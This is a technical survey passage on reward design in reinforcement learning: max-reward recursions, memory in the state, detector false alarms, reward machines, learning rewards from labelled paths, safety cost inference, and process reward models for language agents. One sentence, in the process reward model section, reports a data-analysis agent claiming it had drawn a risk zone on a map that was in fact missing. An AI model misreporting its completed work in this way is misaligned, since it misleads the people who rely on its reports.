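Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Reward Formulation in Reinforcement Learning*, study searches in which only the best result counts, such as drug design, where the most promising molecule may appear in the middle of a run. They therefore replaced the sum in the Bellman recursion with a maximum. If $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, their rule is

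$$Q(s, a) = \max\Big(r(s, a),\; \gamma\, E\big[\max_{a'} Q(s', a')\big]\Big)$$

They prove that applying this rule repeatedly leads to a single solution when the discount is below 1.

When nothing is random, the solution is the largest discounted reward the agent can reach, and the policy needs no memory. A higher future peak can never lower the overall peak, so aiming for the highest future peak is optimal whatever rewards the agent has already collected.

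Gottipati and colleagues tested the rule on a small grid with gold mines, where the agent has 11 steps. The top row yields 26.8 in total and includes the richest mine, worth 9. The bottom row yields 27.5, but its best mine is worth only 6. In all ten runs of each method, ordinary Q-learning ended up choosing the bottom row and the maximum version chose the top row.

For drug design, they compared the best molecules found in 400,000 training steps with those from the same algorithm using summed rewards. The gains were small. For example, the best predicted activity against one HIV target rose from 7.55 to 7.67. They report an improvement on all five measures, but every method in their table, including random search, reached the same best score of 0.948 for drug-likeness. The results were also sensitive to the discount, and the best discount differed between measures.

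When outcomes are random, the 2020 rule can go wrong because, as explained earlier for maxima, it averages over the future before taking the maximum. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) gives a two-step example. The first step always gives a reward of 6. On the second, the agent can gamble, which gives 12 or 0, or play safe, which gives 9 or 7, with equal probability in each case. Without a discount, the expected maximum is (12 + 6)/2 = 9 for the gamble and (9 + 7)/2 = 8 for the safe option, so the gamble is better. The 2020 rule averages the gamble to 6 and the safe option to 8 before comparing each with the first reward. It therefore values them at 6 and 8 and picks the safe option.

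From the second step alone, the safe option really is better, by 8 to 6. The gamble wins only because the agent keeps its 6 if the gamble fails. The right choice therefore depends on the largest reward so far:

| Largest reward so far | Expected maximum, gamble | Expected maximum, safe option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 9 | 8 |

The first reward is always 6 in this example, so a policy without memory could gamble every time. Suppose instead that the first reward is 6 or 0 with equal probability. A policy that takes the largest reward so far as input gambles after a 6 and plays safe after a 0, and it averages 8.5. Without that input, the best policy always plays safe and averages 8.

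Veviurko and colleagues add the largest reward so far, $y$, to the state, so that both the value estimates and the policy can use it. They assume that rewards are never negative, so $y$ can start at 0. After a step with reward $r$, the new value and the recursion are

$$y' = \frac{\max(r, y)}{\gamma}, \qquad V(s, y) = \gamma\, E\big[\max(y',\, V(s', y'))\big]$$

They prove that this recursion also converges, and that its solution is the true expected maximum even when outcomes are random. They divide by $\gamma$ because they discount later rewards. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, an initial reward of 6 counts as much as a reward of 16.4 that comes 100 steps later.

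The paper's experiments use goal-reaching tasks. In one, a ball has 1,000 steps to reach a goal in a maze, and the agent gets intermediate rewards on every cell or only at every second, third or fourth cell of distance from the goal. As these rewards became sparser, the standard versions of two common algorithms, TD3 and PPO, tended to learn poorer policies, while the maximum-reward versions worked at every spacing. When Veviurko and colleagues replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones, their maximum-reward TD3 still solved the maze, but a version using the 2020 recursion was highly inconsistent. In simulated tasks where a robot arm pushes or slides a puck, the maximum-reward version of TD3 learned to reach the goal and the standard version failed.

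The comparisons with standard algorithms change both the objective and the memory, so they don't show how much the memory contributes. The maze with random actions comes closer to isolating the memory's effect, because both maximum-reward versions have the same objective. Veviurko and colleagues also note that safety researchers had derived a recursion like the 2020 one to avoid violating constraints, and that it too was restricted to deterministic problems. The restriction therefore also matters to a designer who wants to keep a peak low.

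### The memory has to be available after training

An ordinary agent no longer needs rewards once it has finished learning, because its policy depends only on the state. But if the state includes the agent's accumulated rewards, the agent must keep receiving rewards after training. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, argue that earlier research had overlooked this. They study agents that receive a separate reward for each of several objectives at every step, with a utility function that combines the totals. If this function is not a weighted sum, the best action can depend on the totals so far.

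Their evidence consists of worked examples, not experiments. Suppose there are two objectives, and the utility of a run is the smaller of its two reward totals. The first step gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and on the second step the agent chooses one of the same two rewards. An agent that knows what it received chooses the other reward and always gets a utility of 4. If it doesn't know, it repeats the first reward half the time, which leaves one total at 0, so its average utility is 2.

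Now add a safe route on which both totals always come to 3, and suppose that the agent can observe its rewards in training but not in use. Vamplew and Foale suggest replacing the missing rewards with a reward model, which learns from the training data to predict the reward for each step. For the uncertain first step, the model can only predict the average, (2, 2). The results depend on when the designer introduces the model:

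| Rewards in training | Rewards in use | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 4 |
| true | predicted | 2 |
| predicted | predicted | 3 |

In the second case, the agent follows a policy that relies on information it no longer has. In the third case, it takes the safe route because it trained with the same information it has when it runs.

A single missing bit can cause the same problem. In the earlier example with a gust of wind, the policy with memory has an expected cost of 11. If the agent is run without the touch sensor, the bit stays at 0 and this policy always takes the detour. Its expected cost is then 12.5, compared with 12 for the best policy trained without the bit.

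In video games and online trading, the system that produces rewards during training usually remains available after training, but with physical robots it may not. Vamplew and Foale cite robots whose training rewards came from thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers, and simulators that compute rewards from internal variables a physical robot cannot observe.

A reward model can recover the memory exactly if the state, action and next state determine the reward and the model is accurate. They don't determine it in the example with two objectives, because the same first step can give either reward. Errors also accumulate, so a model that overestimates energy by 0.01 joules per step is 10 joules too high after 1,000 steps.

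A small memory reduces what the designer has to measure, because the policy needs only the events that update the memory. For energy plus a single penalty, the deployed robot still has to detect touches but no longer has to measure its energy use.

### One false alarm can last the whole run

Suppose a touch detector gives a false alarm on 0.1% of steps, independently at each step. Over 1,000 steps without a touch, the probability of at least one false alarm is

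$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.632$$

The "ever disturbed" bit never returns to 0, so a single false alarm marks the whole run as disturbed. If the detector gives a false alarm on average once per 1,000 steps, about 63% of harmless 1,000-step runs are marked this way. If 1% of runs contain a real disturbance and the detector never misses one, only about 1.6% of the marked runs contain a real disturbance. To keep the chance of a false alarm in a 1,000-step run below 1%, the detector can give at most about one false alarm per 100,000 steps.

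A false alarm can also cause a real disturbance. When the reward combines energy use with a single penalty, the near route is better once the bit is set, so after a false alarm the robot brushes a vase it would otherwise have avoided.

Errors affect other kinds of memory differently. Over the same 1,000 steps, a count of touches will be too high by 1 on average, and the designer can subtract this average error. An energy total stays correct on average if the measurement errors average zero. But a recorded peak tends to be too high. Suppose the true force is always 5 N and each reading is 1 N too high or too low with equal probability. After ten steps, the recorded peak is 6 N with probability 99.9%.

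One remedy is to set the bit only after two alarms in a row. If errors are independent, the probability of setting it falsely over 1,000 steps falls to about 0.1%. This takes three memory values instead of two, because the memory also has to record whether the previous step had an alarm. But the robot then misses any touch that lasts only one step. The remedy also doesn't help if the sensor sticks, because a stuck sensor gives many false alarms in a row.

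### What newer reward machines can and cannot fix

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, covers rewards whose size is noisy. In its main example, an agent has to find equipment, then find gold or platinum, and then take the ore to a market where prices vary. Each transition of a stochastic reward machine therefore has a probability distribution over rewards instead of a fixed reward.

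If the designer already has the machine, this noise does little harm, because only the expected rewards affect which policy is best, and Q-learning still converges. Noise is a much bigger problem for algorithms that infer the machine from experience, because they add states to account for random fluctuations. In the paper's tests, an earlier inference algorithm timed out on both noisy tasks. The new algorithm looks for the smallest machine whose predictions are within a known distance of the observed rewards, and it learned the best policy on both tasks. An alternative that averages repeated runs of the same path was slower on the mining task and got stuck on a farming task, because paths there rarely repeated.

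The algorithm assumes the event labels are correct. If the detector reports a touch that never happened, the machine moves to the wrong state, no matter how well it models the rewards.

The designer of a reward machine usually has to adapt its labelling function to each environment and task. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, replace this function with formulas on the machine's transitions, such as a range of coordinates, that are checked directly against the state. They prove that their learning algorithm, when given the machine, converges under the same conditions as Q-learning. They also provide an algorithm that infers the machine. They report that their methods do better than standard reinforcement learning and as well as existing methods for reward machines.

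Symbolic machines save the designer work but don't remove noise. If the robot's position reading is wrong, a formula about its position can evaluate to true at the wrong moment and change the memory just as a false label would.

*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) presents a method for learning the detector and the machine together from raw observations and rewards. A neural network assigns a probability to each possible event, and the memory holds a probability for each machine state. This can represent uncertainty about what happened, but it doesn't by itself solve the false-alarm problem, because the memory relies on the network's probabilities. If the network assigns a 0.1% probability to a touch on each of 1,000 steps when no touch occurs, the memory's probability of "touched" still rises to 63%. The paper also cites earlier methods that allow for noise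 in the detected events, which causes false alarms.

### Larger states need more data

Memory multiplies the number of states. A building with 100 positions has 200 states with one bit of memory, and up to 102,400 if the memory records which of ten stages the robot has completed. An agent that learns each state's value separately needs experience of every state that matters.

Training with the added memory is hardest when the agent has to learn from a fixed set of recorded runs. If only 1% of 1,000 recorded runs include a touch, the agent has just ten runs to learn from about what to do afterwards. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) studies this setting for utilities that combine several totals. Its state includes the accumulated rewards and a clock, and its reward is the change in utility at each step.

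Kim and colleagues' derivation assumes that the data cover every action at every reachable combination of physical state, accumulated rewards and time. As they acknowledge, this is stricter than the usual requirement, which ignores accumulated rewards, and it becomes harder to meet as the number of objectives grows.

In one of their tests, a taxi has 50 steps to serve two groups of passengers. A policy trained to balance the groups within each run has to consider the totals so far. For example, after 25 steps and three deliveries for group 1, it switches to group 2. A policy trained to balance only the averages over many runs continues with group 1. It serves only one group per run, group 1 on some runs and group 2 on others. On a log-scaled measure of utility within each run, the first policy scored 1.197 and the second scored 0.110.

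Once the memory is in the state, a standard algorithm may be good enough. IQL is an existing algorithm for learning from recorded data. In a maze with three goals, an adapted version of IQL scored 7.20 on utility within each run, compared with 6.79 for AETDICE. In a maze with two goals, the adapted IQL scored 6.56 and AETDICE scored 6.67.

Kim and colleagues did not measure whether the added memory slowed learning. The closest evidence is that they widened their networks from 768 to 1,024 units for the three-goal maze to accommodate the additional totals.

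Dewidar and Umili's results suggest that more memory doesn't always slow learning. They trained agents on navigation tasks, such as visiting items in a given order, using either coordinates or images as observations. Agents with 5-state and 30-state memory machines earned almost the same rewards during training. Both generally did better than agents with a recurrent neural network, which learns its own summary of the past, especially on tasks with items to avoid throughout the run. But the tasks stayed the same when the machine grew, so many of the 30 states may have been redundant, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when a task requires more memory. The tests also assumed that the designer knows the number of event types.

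An agent that knows the memory's update rules can make up for some of the missing experience. Suppose the robot takes the near route from the doorway without having touched anything. The reward for the step is −7, including the penalty, but under the rules it would have been −2 after an earlier touch. The agent can therefore update both values from one step of experience. Krug and Neider's algorithm does this for every machine state, as an earlier algorithm did for ordinary reward machines. The method is valid if the memory affects only the rewards and not how the environment responds.

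The same method can fill gaps in recorded data. In the example with 1,000 runs, the 990 runs without a touch can also help train the values for "touched". Kim and colleagues similarly use each recorded step to train the value estimates for all clock times in the run. They leave the accumulated rewards as recorded but mention that starting some recorded runs with nonzero totals could improve coverage.

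### A checklist for an implementation

A replay test can catch many errors before training starts. The designer computes the property directly from each complete recorded path, then runs the same path step by step through the code that updates the memory and assigns the rewards. The undiscounted rewards on every path should add up to the property's final value minus its starting value.

This test reveals mistakes in the order of operations. If the code sets the "ever disturbed" bit before computing the reward, the bit is already 1 when the code checks for an earlier touch, so the first touch gets a reward of 0. Similarly, for peak force, updating the maximum before computing the reward makes every increment 0.

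A designer can judge an implementation with these checks:

1. Run the replay test on paths with no event, an event on the first step, an event on the last step, and repeated events. Include a run that a time limit cuts short.
2. Replay two runs in a row to check that the memory resets. If the bit stays set, a touch in the second run gets no reward.
3. If training uses a discount, repeat the test with it and check that the totals still rank the paths correctly.
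4. Confirm that both the policy and the value estimates receive the memory. Then change the memory by hand in a state where it should affect the choice. At the doorway, a trained robot should take the near route if the bit is 1 and the detour if it is 0.
5. List every sensor that updates the memory and confirm that it will be available in use. If one will be missing, train the agent with the substitute that it will have.
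6. Measure the detector's false-alarm rate $p$ on recordings that a person has checked, and compute $1 - (1-p)^T$ for runs of $T$ steps. The replay test cannot find these errors if both calculations use the same detector.
7. Count how often the training data contain each combination of state and memory value, especially those that follow rare events.
8. Interrupt a run and restart the controller. The memory should still contain what happened before the interruption.
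9. Train a second agent without the memory and score both agents by the true property. If they do equally well, either the task doesn't need the memory or the first agent has not learned to use it.

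## When the property is known only from labelled paths

The replay test works only if the designer can compute the property from a recorded path. Often nobody has written the property down. Instead, a person watches a robot's run and scores it, or a safety monitor reports only that something went wrong. The designer then has to infer a reward from these labels, which is known as *reward modelling*. The usual method assigns a reward to each kind of step and adjusts these rewards until their sum along each path matches that path's label.

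This method assumes that the property is additive. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, describe this as the typical assumption in the field, under which a person judges each step on its own and sums the judgements. They doubt that people do this when watching a whole run, because what someone has already seen can affect how they judge the rest.

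### An error that more data will not remove

Suppose an observer labels the four paths of the two-leg building by whether the robot ever disturbed the vase. A least-squares fit gives per-step rewards of 0.625 for a near route and 0.125 for a detour, on either leg.

| Path | Label | Prediction | Label minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| near, near | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| near, detour | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
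| detour, near | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| detour, detour | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The errors have one sign on the two paths whose legs match and the opposite sign on the two whose legs differ. The swap test compares these two pairs, whose labels add up to 1 and 2, and the fit spreads this difference evenly over the four paths. A million labelled runs, a quarter of them on each path, would lead to the same predictions, because the observers made no mistakes for more data to average out.

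If some paths are rarer than others, most of the error falls on the rare ones. Suppose only 1% of the recorded runs take both detours and the other three paths are equally common. The best fit now predicts 0.92 for detour-detour, 0.97 for the mixed paths and 1.03 for near-near. Its mean squared error is 0.009, which looks much better than the 0.0625 for the balanced data. But predicting 0.99 for every path would give an error of 0.0099, almost as good, so the fitted reward contains very little information about the only path without a disturbance.

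This can change what the robot does. Suppose the robot should minimize energy plus a single penalty of 8 joules for any disturbance. The totals are 12 joules for near-near, 15 for the mixed paths and 10 for detour-detour, so it should take both detours. With the reward from the balanced data, each near route adds a penalty of 4 joules but saves only 3 joules of energy, so the robot takes both detours. With the reward from the skewed data, the penalty for each near route is only 0.44 joules, so the robot takes two near routes.

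### A test on paths held back from training

A designer can look for this error before training an agent. The first step is to set aside some complete paths, fit the rewards to the rest, and predict the labels of the paths set aside.

Some error is normal because labels are noisy. If two people label the same paths independently, half the mean squared difference between their labels estimates the noise variance. If this is 0.04, an additive model of an additive property should approach a squared error of 0.04 on the held-back paths as the data grow. For "ever disturbed" with balanced data, the error levels off at 0.04 + 0.0625 = 0.1025, where 0.0625 is the error an additive model would have even without noise.

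An error that stays above the noise can also mean that the model is too simple or that there are too few paths. To check for missing memory directly, the designer can take paths that meet in one state and sort them into four groups, by what happened before that state and what happened after it. With $\bar L$ as the average label in a group, the quantity to compute is

$$\bar L(pq) + \bar L(p'q') - \bar L(pq') - \bar L(p'q)$$

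This is the swap test with averages in place of exact scores. The result should be close to 0 for an additive property, and it is −1 for "ever disturbed". With 25 paths in each group and a noise variance of 0.04, the standard error is 0.08, so chance could not explain a result of −1.

In a large environment, few recorded paths pass through exactly the same state. The designer can then join the first half of one run to the second half of another that was in nearly the same situation, and ask people to label the result. Another option is to fit a second model that carries a summary of the past and compare the two models on the same held-out paths. If the second model has a lower error, that is evidence that history matters. The comparison should not use the training paths, because a larger model can also lower its error there by memorising noise.

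The test covers only the kinds of path in the data. If no recorded run touches the vase twice, the remaining labels are 1, 1 and 0, and a reward of 1 for each near route fits them exactly. This model passes the test but predicts 2 for a path that takes the near route both times.

### Learning the memory along with the reward

When the test fails and nobody knows what the missing memory is, the designer can try to learn it from the labels. Early and colleagues assume that the label $G$ of a path has the form

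$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

Here $h$ is the memory and $\delta$ is its update rule. The structure is the same as in the increment scheme, but now the reward $R$, $\delta$ and the starting memory are all unknown. The method searches for the combination that minimises the squared error of the totals. It assumes that the memory affects only the rewards, not how the environment responds.

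Early and colleagues point out that this is a case of *multiple instance learning*, in which labels belong to collections of items and the items themselves have none. They compared four models. The first has no memory: it scores each step separately and adds up the scores. The other three use an LSTM, a neural network that carries a list of numbers from one step to the next:

- An existing design reads the whole path and predicts the total from its final memory. It produces no step rewards, so the researchers computed them afterwards as differences between successive predictions.
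- A new design produces a reward at every step and adds these up, so training acts on the rewards themselves.
- An extended version also passes the current step directly to the part that computes the reward, so the memory only has to hold information about the past.

The models were tested on five tasks. In the first four, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps and earns rewards in a treasure zone. The state contains only the agent's position.

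| Task | Reward | Memory it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | −1 per step in the zone for the first 50 steps, then +1 | a clock |
| Moving | +1 per step in a zone that slides left and right | a clock |
| Key | +1 per step in the zone, but only after collecting a key | one bit |
| Charger | proportional to the charge collected in another area | charge level, 51 values |
| Lunar Lander | for 50 steps on the landing pad, then for taking off and hovering | steps on the pad, 51 values |

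The labels came from formulas, not from people. For each of the first four tasks, the data consisted of 5,000 paths of random actions, which the researchers filtered to get a range of outcomes. In the Key task, for example, half the paths reach the treasure with the key. The results for this task, averaged over ten repeats, were:

| Model | Squared error, path total | Squared error, step reward |
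|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| LSTM, predicts the total only | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| LSTM, reward at every step | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| LSTM, reward at every step, direct input | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The memoryless model's typical error on a path total is therefore about 2.8, compared with about 0.6 for the models with memory. It also predicted totals very poorly on the other tasks. It did well on a simpler dataset in which a switch determined the reward and every step showed the switch's position. When the reward depended instead on a dial that earlier steps had turned, its squared error was 5.489, while the LSTM models had errors between 0.111 and 0.434. So comparing the models' errors correctly showed which tasks needed memory.

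The model in the second row of the table predicted the totals best, but its step rewards were hardly more accurate than those of the memoryless model. Its training checked only the prediction for the finished path, so it didn't constrain the values on unfinished paths. A good fit to the labels therefore doesn't prove that the step rewards are right. Errors in the step rewards matter more when the agent trains with a discount, as it did here (0.99), because the total then depends on when each reward arrives.

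Early and colleagues next trained agents on the learned rewards and added the learned memory to the agent's state. Agents with the fourth model scored highest on the true reward. On Timer and Lunar Lander, they even did better than agents given the true reward and the true memory. The researchers suggest that the learned memory was easier to use and that the learned rewards gave better guidance along the way. In Lunar Lander, only agents with the fourth model reliably learned to hover. Agents given the true reward but no memory did poorly on these tasks.

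The paper's Lunar Lander prediction errors come from the best five of ten models, because most of the others got stuck at a poor fit during training. The stuck models tended to predict negative rewards, although this task has none, and made up for them with positive rewards that were too high. The sum doesn't reveal such errors. The researchers also knew in advance that a memory of two numbers would be enough. A designer who doesn't know the required size can increase the memory until the error on held-back paths stops falling.

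To simulate unreliable observers, the researchers swapped labels between paths on the first four tasks. On every measure except the step rewards in Timer, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the fourth model did as badly as the memoryless model with clean labels. Real people may be harder to learn from, since they find it easier to compare two paths than to score one.

When people label the paths, the apparent need for memory may also come from their psychology and not from the task. By the *peak-end rule*, people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. Suppose one holiday has three days worth 6, 6 and 6, and another has days worth 2, 9 and 6. The first has the higher sum, 18 against 17, but the second has the higher average of its best and last days, 7.5 against 6, so by the rule people would rate it higher. A model with memory could learn to predict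 these ratings, and an agent trained on it would plan holidays with one spectacular day. Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should aim for the biased rating or the unbiased one. The held-back test can't settle this, because a model that reproduces the bias predicts the labels better.

A designer who already knows what to remember doesn't need to learn the memory. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses an automaton that tracks which subtasks the agent has completed, like a reward machine without rewards on its transitions. It ranks pairs of paths by their progress through the automaton and trains a model to learn the reward from these rankings, with the automaton's state as part of the agent's state. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose the reward values by hand. However, the rankings don't determine the reward's unit, so a designer who wants to weigh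 the reward against energy use in joules still has to calibrate it.

### Step costs from a single safety label

Safety labels often contain even less information than a mark. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, start from labels that only accept or reject a path, or the part of it up to some checkpoint. They assume that a violation cannot be undone. Their model gives each step a factor $f_t$ between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the predicted probability that no violation has occurred so far. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

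$$-\log P(\text{no violation}) = \sum_t (-\log f_t)$$

For "ever disturbed", multiplying the scores removes the crossed errors without any memory. With a factor of 0 for a near route and 1 for a detour, the products are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which matches "never disturbed". Multiplying the scores is therefore worth trying before adding memory.

The violations in the TraCeS experiments are harder to predict, because they occur when an accumulated cost passes a limit, and the agent is given neither the cost nor the limit. The same step may be acceptable early in a run but cause a violation later. TraCeS therefore uses a network to keep a running summary of the path, and each step's score depends on the summary before and after that step.

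In training, the step cost is $-\log f_t$, and the expected sum of these costs must stay below $-\log d$, where $d$ is the required proportion of acceptable runs. Low and colleagues prove that, if the predicted probabilities are accurate, a policy that meets this limit also meets the original requirement. But the limit can be much stricter than the requirement. In their experiments, $d$ is 0.9, so the limit is about 0.105, while the cost of a single step can be as high as 7. If a fraction $q$ of runs contains one such step and the other runs have zero cost, $7q$ must be at most 0.105, so the agent may violate the constraint on only 1.5% of runs, although the requirement allows 10%.

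On the eight tasks in the paper's main table, the true cost limit was 25. TraCeS met it on all eight, with average costs between 11.3 and 24.1. A simpler network that also wasn't given the cost or the limit exceeded the limit on five. TraCeS needed between 2,749 and 5,830 labelled paths per task, and the simpler network needed 6,000 or 12,000. The comparison doesn't show how much the history contributed, because TraCeS also selects the paths whose labels are predicted to be most informative. Its cautious policies earned less reward on some tasks. On a walking task where both methods met the limit, TraCeS earned a reward of 2,211, compared with 2,491 for the simpler network.

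The step costs tended to peak close to when the true cost passed the limit. But Low and colleagues describe them as substitutes useful for control, not as a reconstruction of the true cost. Once the predicted probability is close to 0, the labels give almost no information about the factors that follow. In the two-leg building, for example, they hardly determine the cost of a second touch.

In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) work with a fixed set of recorded runs, so they can't ask for more labels. Each unsafe run stops at its first violation and has the label 1, while safe runs have the label 0. An LSTM predicts the label from the path so far. Each step's cost is the change in this prediction, with a correction added at the last step so that the costs sum to the label.

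Suppose the predictions over four steps are 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, and the run then stops with a violation. The costs are 0.1, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.7, which add up to 1. The negative cost gives the agent credit for moving out of danger on the third step. TraCeS can't give such credit, because its factors never exceed 1.

Each of these step costs is the change in the path's value from one step to the next, with learned values for unfinished paths, and it depends on the whole path so far. Gelo and colleagues prove that these costs give the same best policy as a single cost at the violation. Their proof adds up the costs without a discount, but their definition of a run's total cost includes one, and discounted costs no longer telescope. The definition also treats each cost as a function of only the current state and action, although two paths that reach the same state can have different predictions.

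The property is already additive here because the run stops at the first violation, as the vase run did at the first touch. In the driving task, a violation means coming within a set distance of another vehicle, which can be read from the state, so a single cost of 1 would be exact without any memory. The history-dependent costs still help because they move part of the cost to earlier steps, when the agent can still avoid the violation.

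In the driving task and a task where a robot arm reaches past a hazard, the method led to fewer violations than the single cost at the end or a classifier given one state and action at a time. The paper reports a roughly fivefold reduction. But the classifier's scores don't have to add up to the label, so the comparison with it doesn't separate the effect of using history from the effect of making the scores sum exactly to the label. The researchers found no statistically significant loss of reward in driving (p = 0.35), but with a few training runs per method, the test could easily miss a moderate loss.

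Training compares the label only with the LSTM's prediction for the complete path, as in the model whose step rewards were poor in the Key task. Gelo and colleagues also caution that the costs reflect statistical associations, so a step can receive a high cost because violations often follow it, even if it doesn't cause them.

### Text as a whole and text in pieces

A language model writes a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the state is the whole text so far, any score of the finished text splits into increments without extra memory, as noted earlier. But a reward model usually computes its score from a *representation* of the text, a list of numbers produced by a neural network. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) prove that the score still splits into increments if different beginnings always have different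 representations.

They assume that the representations of two texts determine at which positions the texts still have the same beginning, and that beginnings of different lengths from the same text have different representations. The reward for each token is then the increment in the text's score. The theorem guarantees that such rewards exist, but not that they are informative, since putting the whole score on the end-of-text token also satisfies it.

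Direct preference optimisation, a widely used method, has rewards of this form. It trains a language model on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. Dong and colleagues write its implied reward as a sum over tokens. Each term compares the token's probability under the trained model with its probability under the original model, given the prompt and all the text before it. Every term can therefore depend on everything written so far.

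The assumption fails if the representation leaves out too much. For example, if it records only how often each word occurs, a text that introduces $x$ before $y$ can have the same representation as one that introduces $y$ before $x$. The two texts then receive the same score, however many labels the designer collects.

Scoring one step at a time also loses the memory. Suppose a label of 1 means that a two-sentence report is consistent:

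| | "Open it to traffic." | "Keep it closed." |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge passed inspection." | 1 | 0 |
| "The bridge failed inspection." | 0 | 1 |

Each sentence appears in one consistent report and one inconsistent report. A model that scores the sentences separately and adds the scores can't do better than predict 0.5 for all four reports.

Process reward models score the steps of a language model's work. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) describe a version in which each step's score depends on the full history, and the score of the whole run is the sum or mean of the step scores. They tested three existing models of this kind on agents that analyse data by writing and running code. When one of them chose among 16 attempts at each problem, accuracy rose from 32.67% to 40.00%, but none of the three did better than a majority vote among the attempts.

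Qiu and colleagues identify two kinds of mistake. The first is penalising useful failures, such as guessing the name of a data column, getting an error message and then correcting the name. Whether the wrong guess does harm depends on what the agent does next. A sum can handle this with a penalty of 1 for the error and a reward of 1 for fixing it, as long as the model has a memory of whether an error is still open. Their own model, DataPRM, instead gives correctable and fatal errors separate scores.

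The second mistake was to miss errors that produce no error message. In one case, an agent reported that it had drawn a risk zone on a map, and its code ran normally, but the zone was missing from the image. The text so far doesn't show this error, which is visible only in the image file. When an agent works on files, the text is only part of the state, so a reward model has to inspect the files as well. DataPRM does this by running its own checks. Using it to choose among several attempts improved results by 7.21% on one benchmark and 11.28% on another.

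Disagreement between people can cause errors that adding memory can't remove. In an example from Dong and colleagues, two thirds of people prefer answer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. In the standard model of such choices, the difference in reward between two answers equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other, which is log 2 for each pair here. The differences A − B, B − C and C − A would therefore have to add up to 3 log 2, about 2.08, but they add up to 0 whatever the three rewards are. Memory doesn't help because the full text of each answer is already available.

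A representation that gives A and C the same features hides the contradiction, but the model must then predict an even split between them, although only a third of people prefer A. Dong and colleagues conclude that richer representations reduce one kind of error and increase the other, and in their experiments the total error was often lowest at an intermediate size. But a richer representation can't raise the lowest achievable error, because the reward doesn't have to depend on the additional features. In the example, the best prediction with either representation is an even split for every pair. The minimum at an intermediate size therefore probably comes from how they obtained the rewards. A designer who finds such cycles has to decide whose preferences the reward should follow, or fit separate rewards for groups of people who agree.

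## Thresholds, risk and what could have happened

Memory can't resolve contradictions between people's preferences, and even some consistent goals can't be written as per-step rewards with memory. Suppose the robot in the two-leg building is given three instructions: use at most 8 joules on each run, use about the same energy on every run, and always be able to get back to the start. In general, per-step rewards alone can't express any of them. For the first, it is enough to remember the energy used so far, because a run's total shows whether it stayed within 8 joules. Remembering the run doesn't help with the second, because variation between runs is a property of the policy rather than of a single run. It doesn't settle the third either, because whether the robot could have gone back depends on the building, which may have a door that locks behind it.

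### Curved functions of a total

With a budget of 8 joules, "over budget" is 1 on detour-detour, which uses 10 joules, and 0 on the other three paths. It fails the swap test because 0 + 1 does not equal 0 + 0. The number of joules over budget fails too (0 + 2 against 0 + 0), and so does the square of the energy (16 + 100 against 49 + 49). Energy is additive, but in each of these functions the effect of a joule on the second leg depends on how much energy the first leg used.

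Curved functions are also the usual way to describe risk aversion. For example, someone may prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Averaging the square roots of the rewards produces this preference, since √5 is about 2.24 and half of √11 is about 1.66. A designer might hope for a new per-step reward whose return is the square root of the original return, so that an ordinary algorithm would avoid such gambles.

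Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that this is impossible. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the returns from two per-step rewards with the same discount, which must be at least 0.5. If they rank all endless sequences of states and actions in the same order, then

$$G_1 = b\,G_2 + a \quad \text{for some } a \text{ and some } b > 0$$

So the only possible transformation is an *affine* one, which changes just the unit and zero point. This rules out the exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic functions that economists use to model risk aversion.

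With a discount of at least 0.5, sequences that mix two actions can have any return between that of always taking the first and that of always taking the second, much as binary digits can represent any number between 0 and 1. Suppose that under $G_1$, always taking action $b$ has a return exactly halfway between those of always taking $a$ and always taking $c$. Some sequence of $a$ and $c$ then has the same return as always taking $b$. The two must also tie under $G_2$, so $b$ is halfway between $a$ and $c$ there too. The same reasoning fixes the relative position of every action.

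Skalse and Abate leave open whether the condition on the discount is necessary, but some lower limit on the discount is. Suppose there is one state, with three actions whose rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the discount is 0.1. The first step on which two sequences differ decides which has the higher return. Relative to that step's weight, it changes the return by at least 0.5, while all later steps together change it by at most about 0.11. Raising the middle reward to 0.6 leaves the order of all sequences unchanged, but the new returns are not an affine transformation of the old ones. In practice, discounts are nearly always well above 0.5.

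The theorem covers all sequences, including those that a particular environment makes impossible. If all possible paths to any given state have the same total, the state determines the total, and any function of the total can be written as a sum of per-step rewards. Skalse and Abate give tree-shaped environments as an example, but object that such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment and would lead to different behaviour in other environments.

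### Repairing a budget with a running total

The increment can again serve as the reward. If $c$ is the energy used so far and $e$ the energy of the next step, the reward for any function $f$ of the total is

$$f(c + e) - f(c)$$

and the memory is $c$. If $f$ is the number of joules over a budget of 8, a detour on the second leg has a penalty of 2 after a detour and 0 after a near route.

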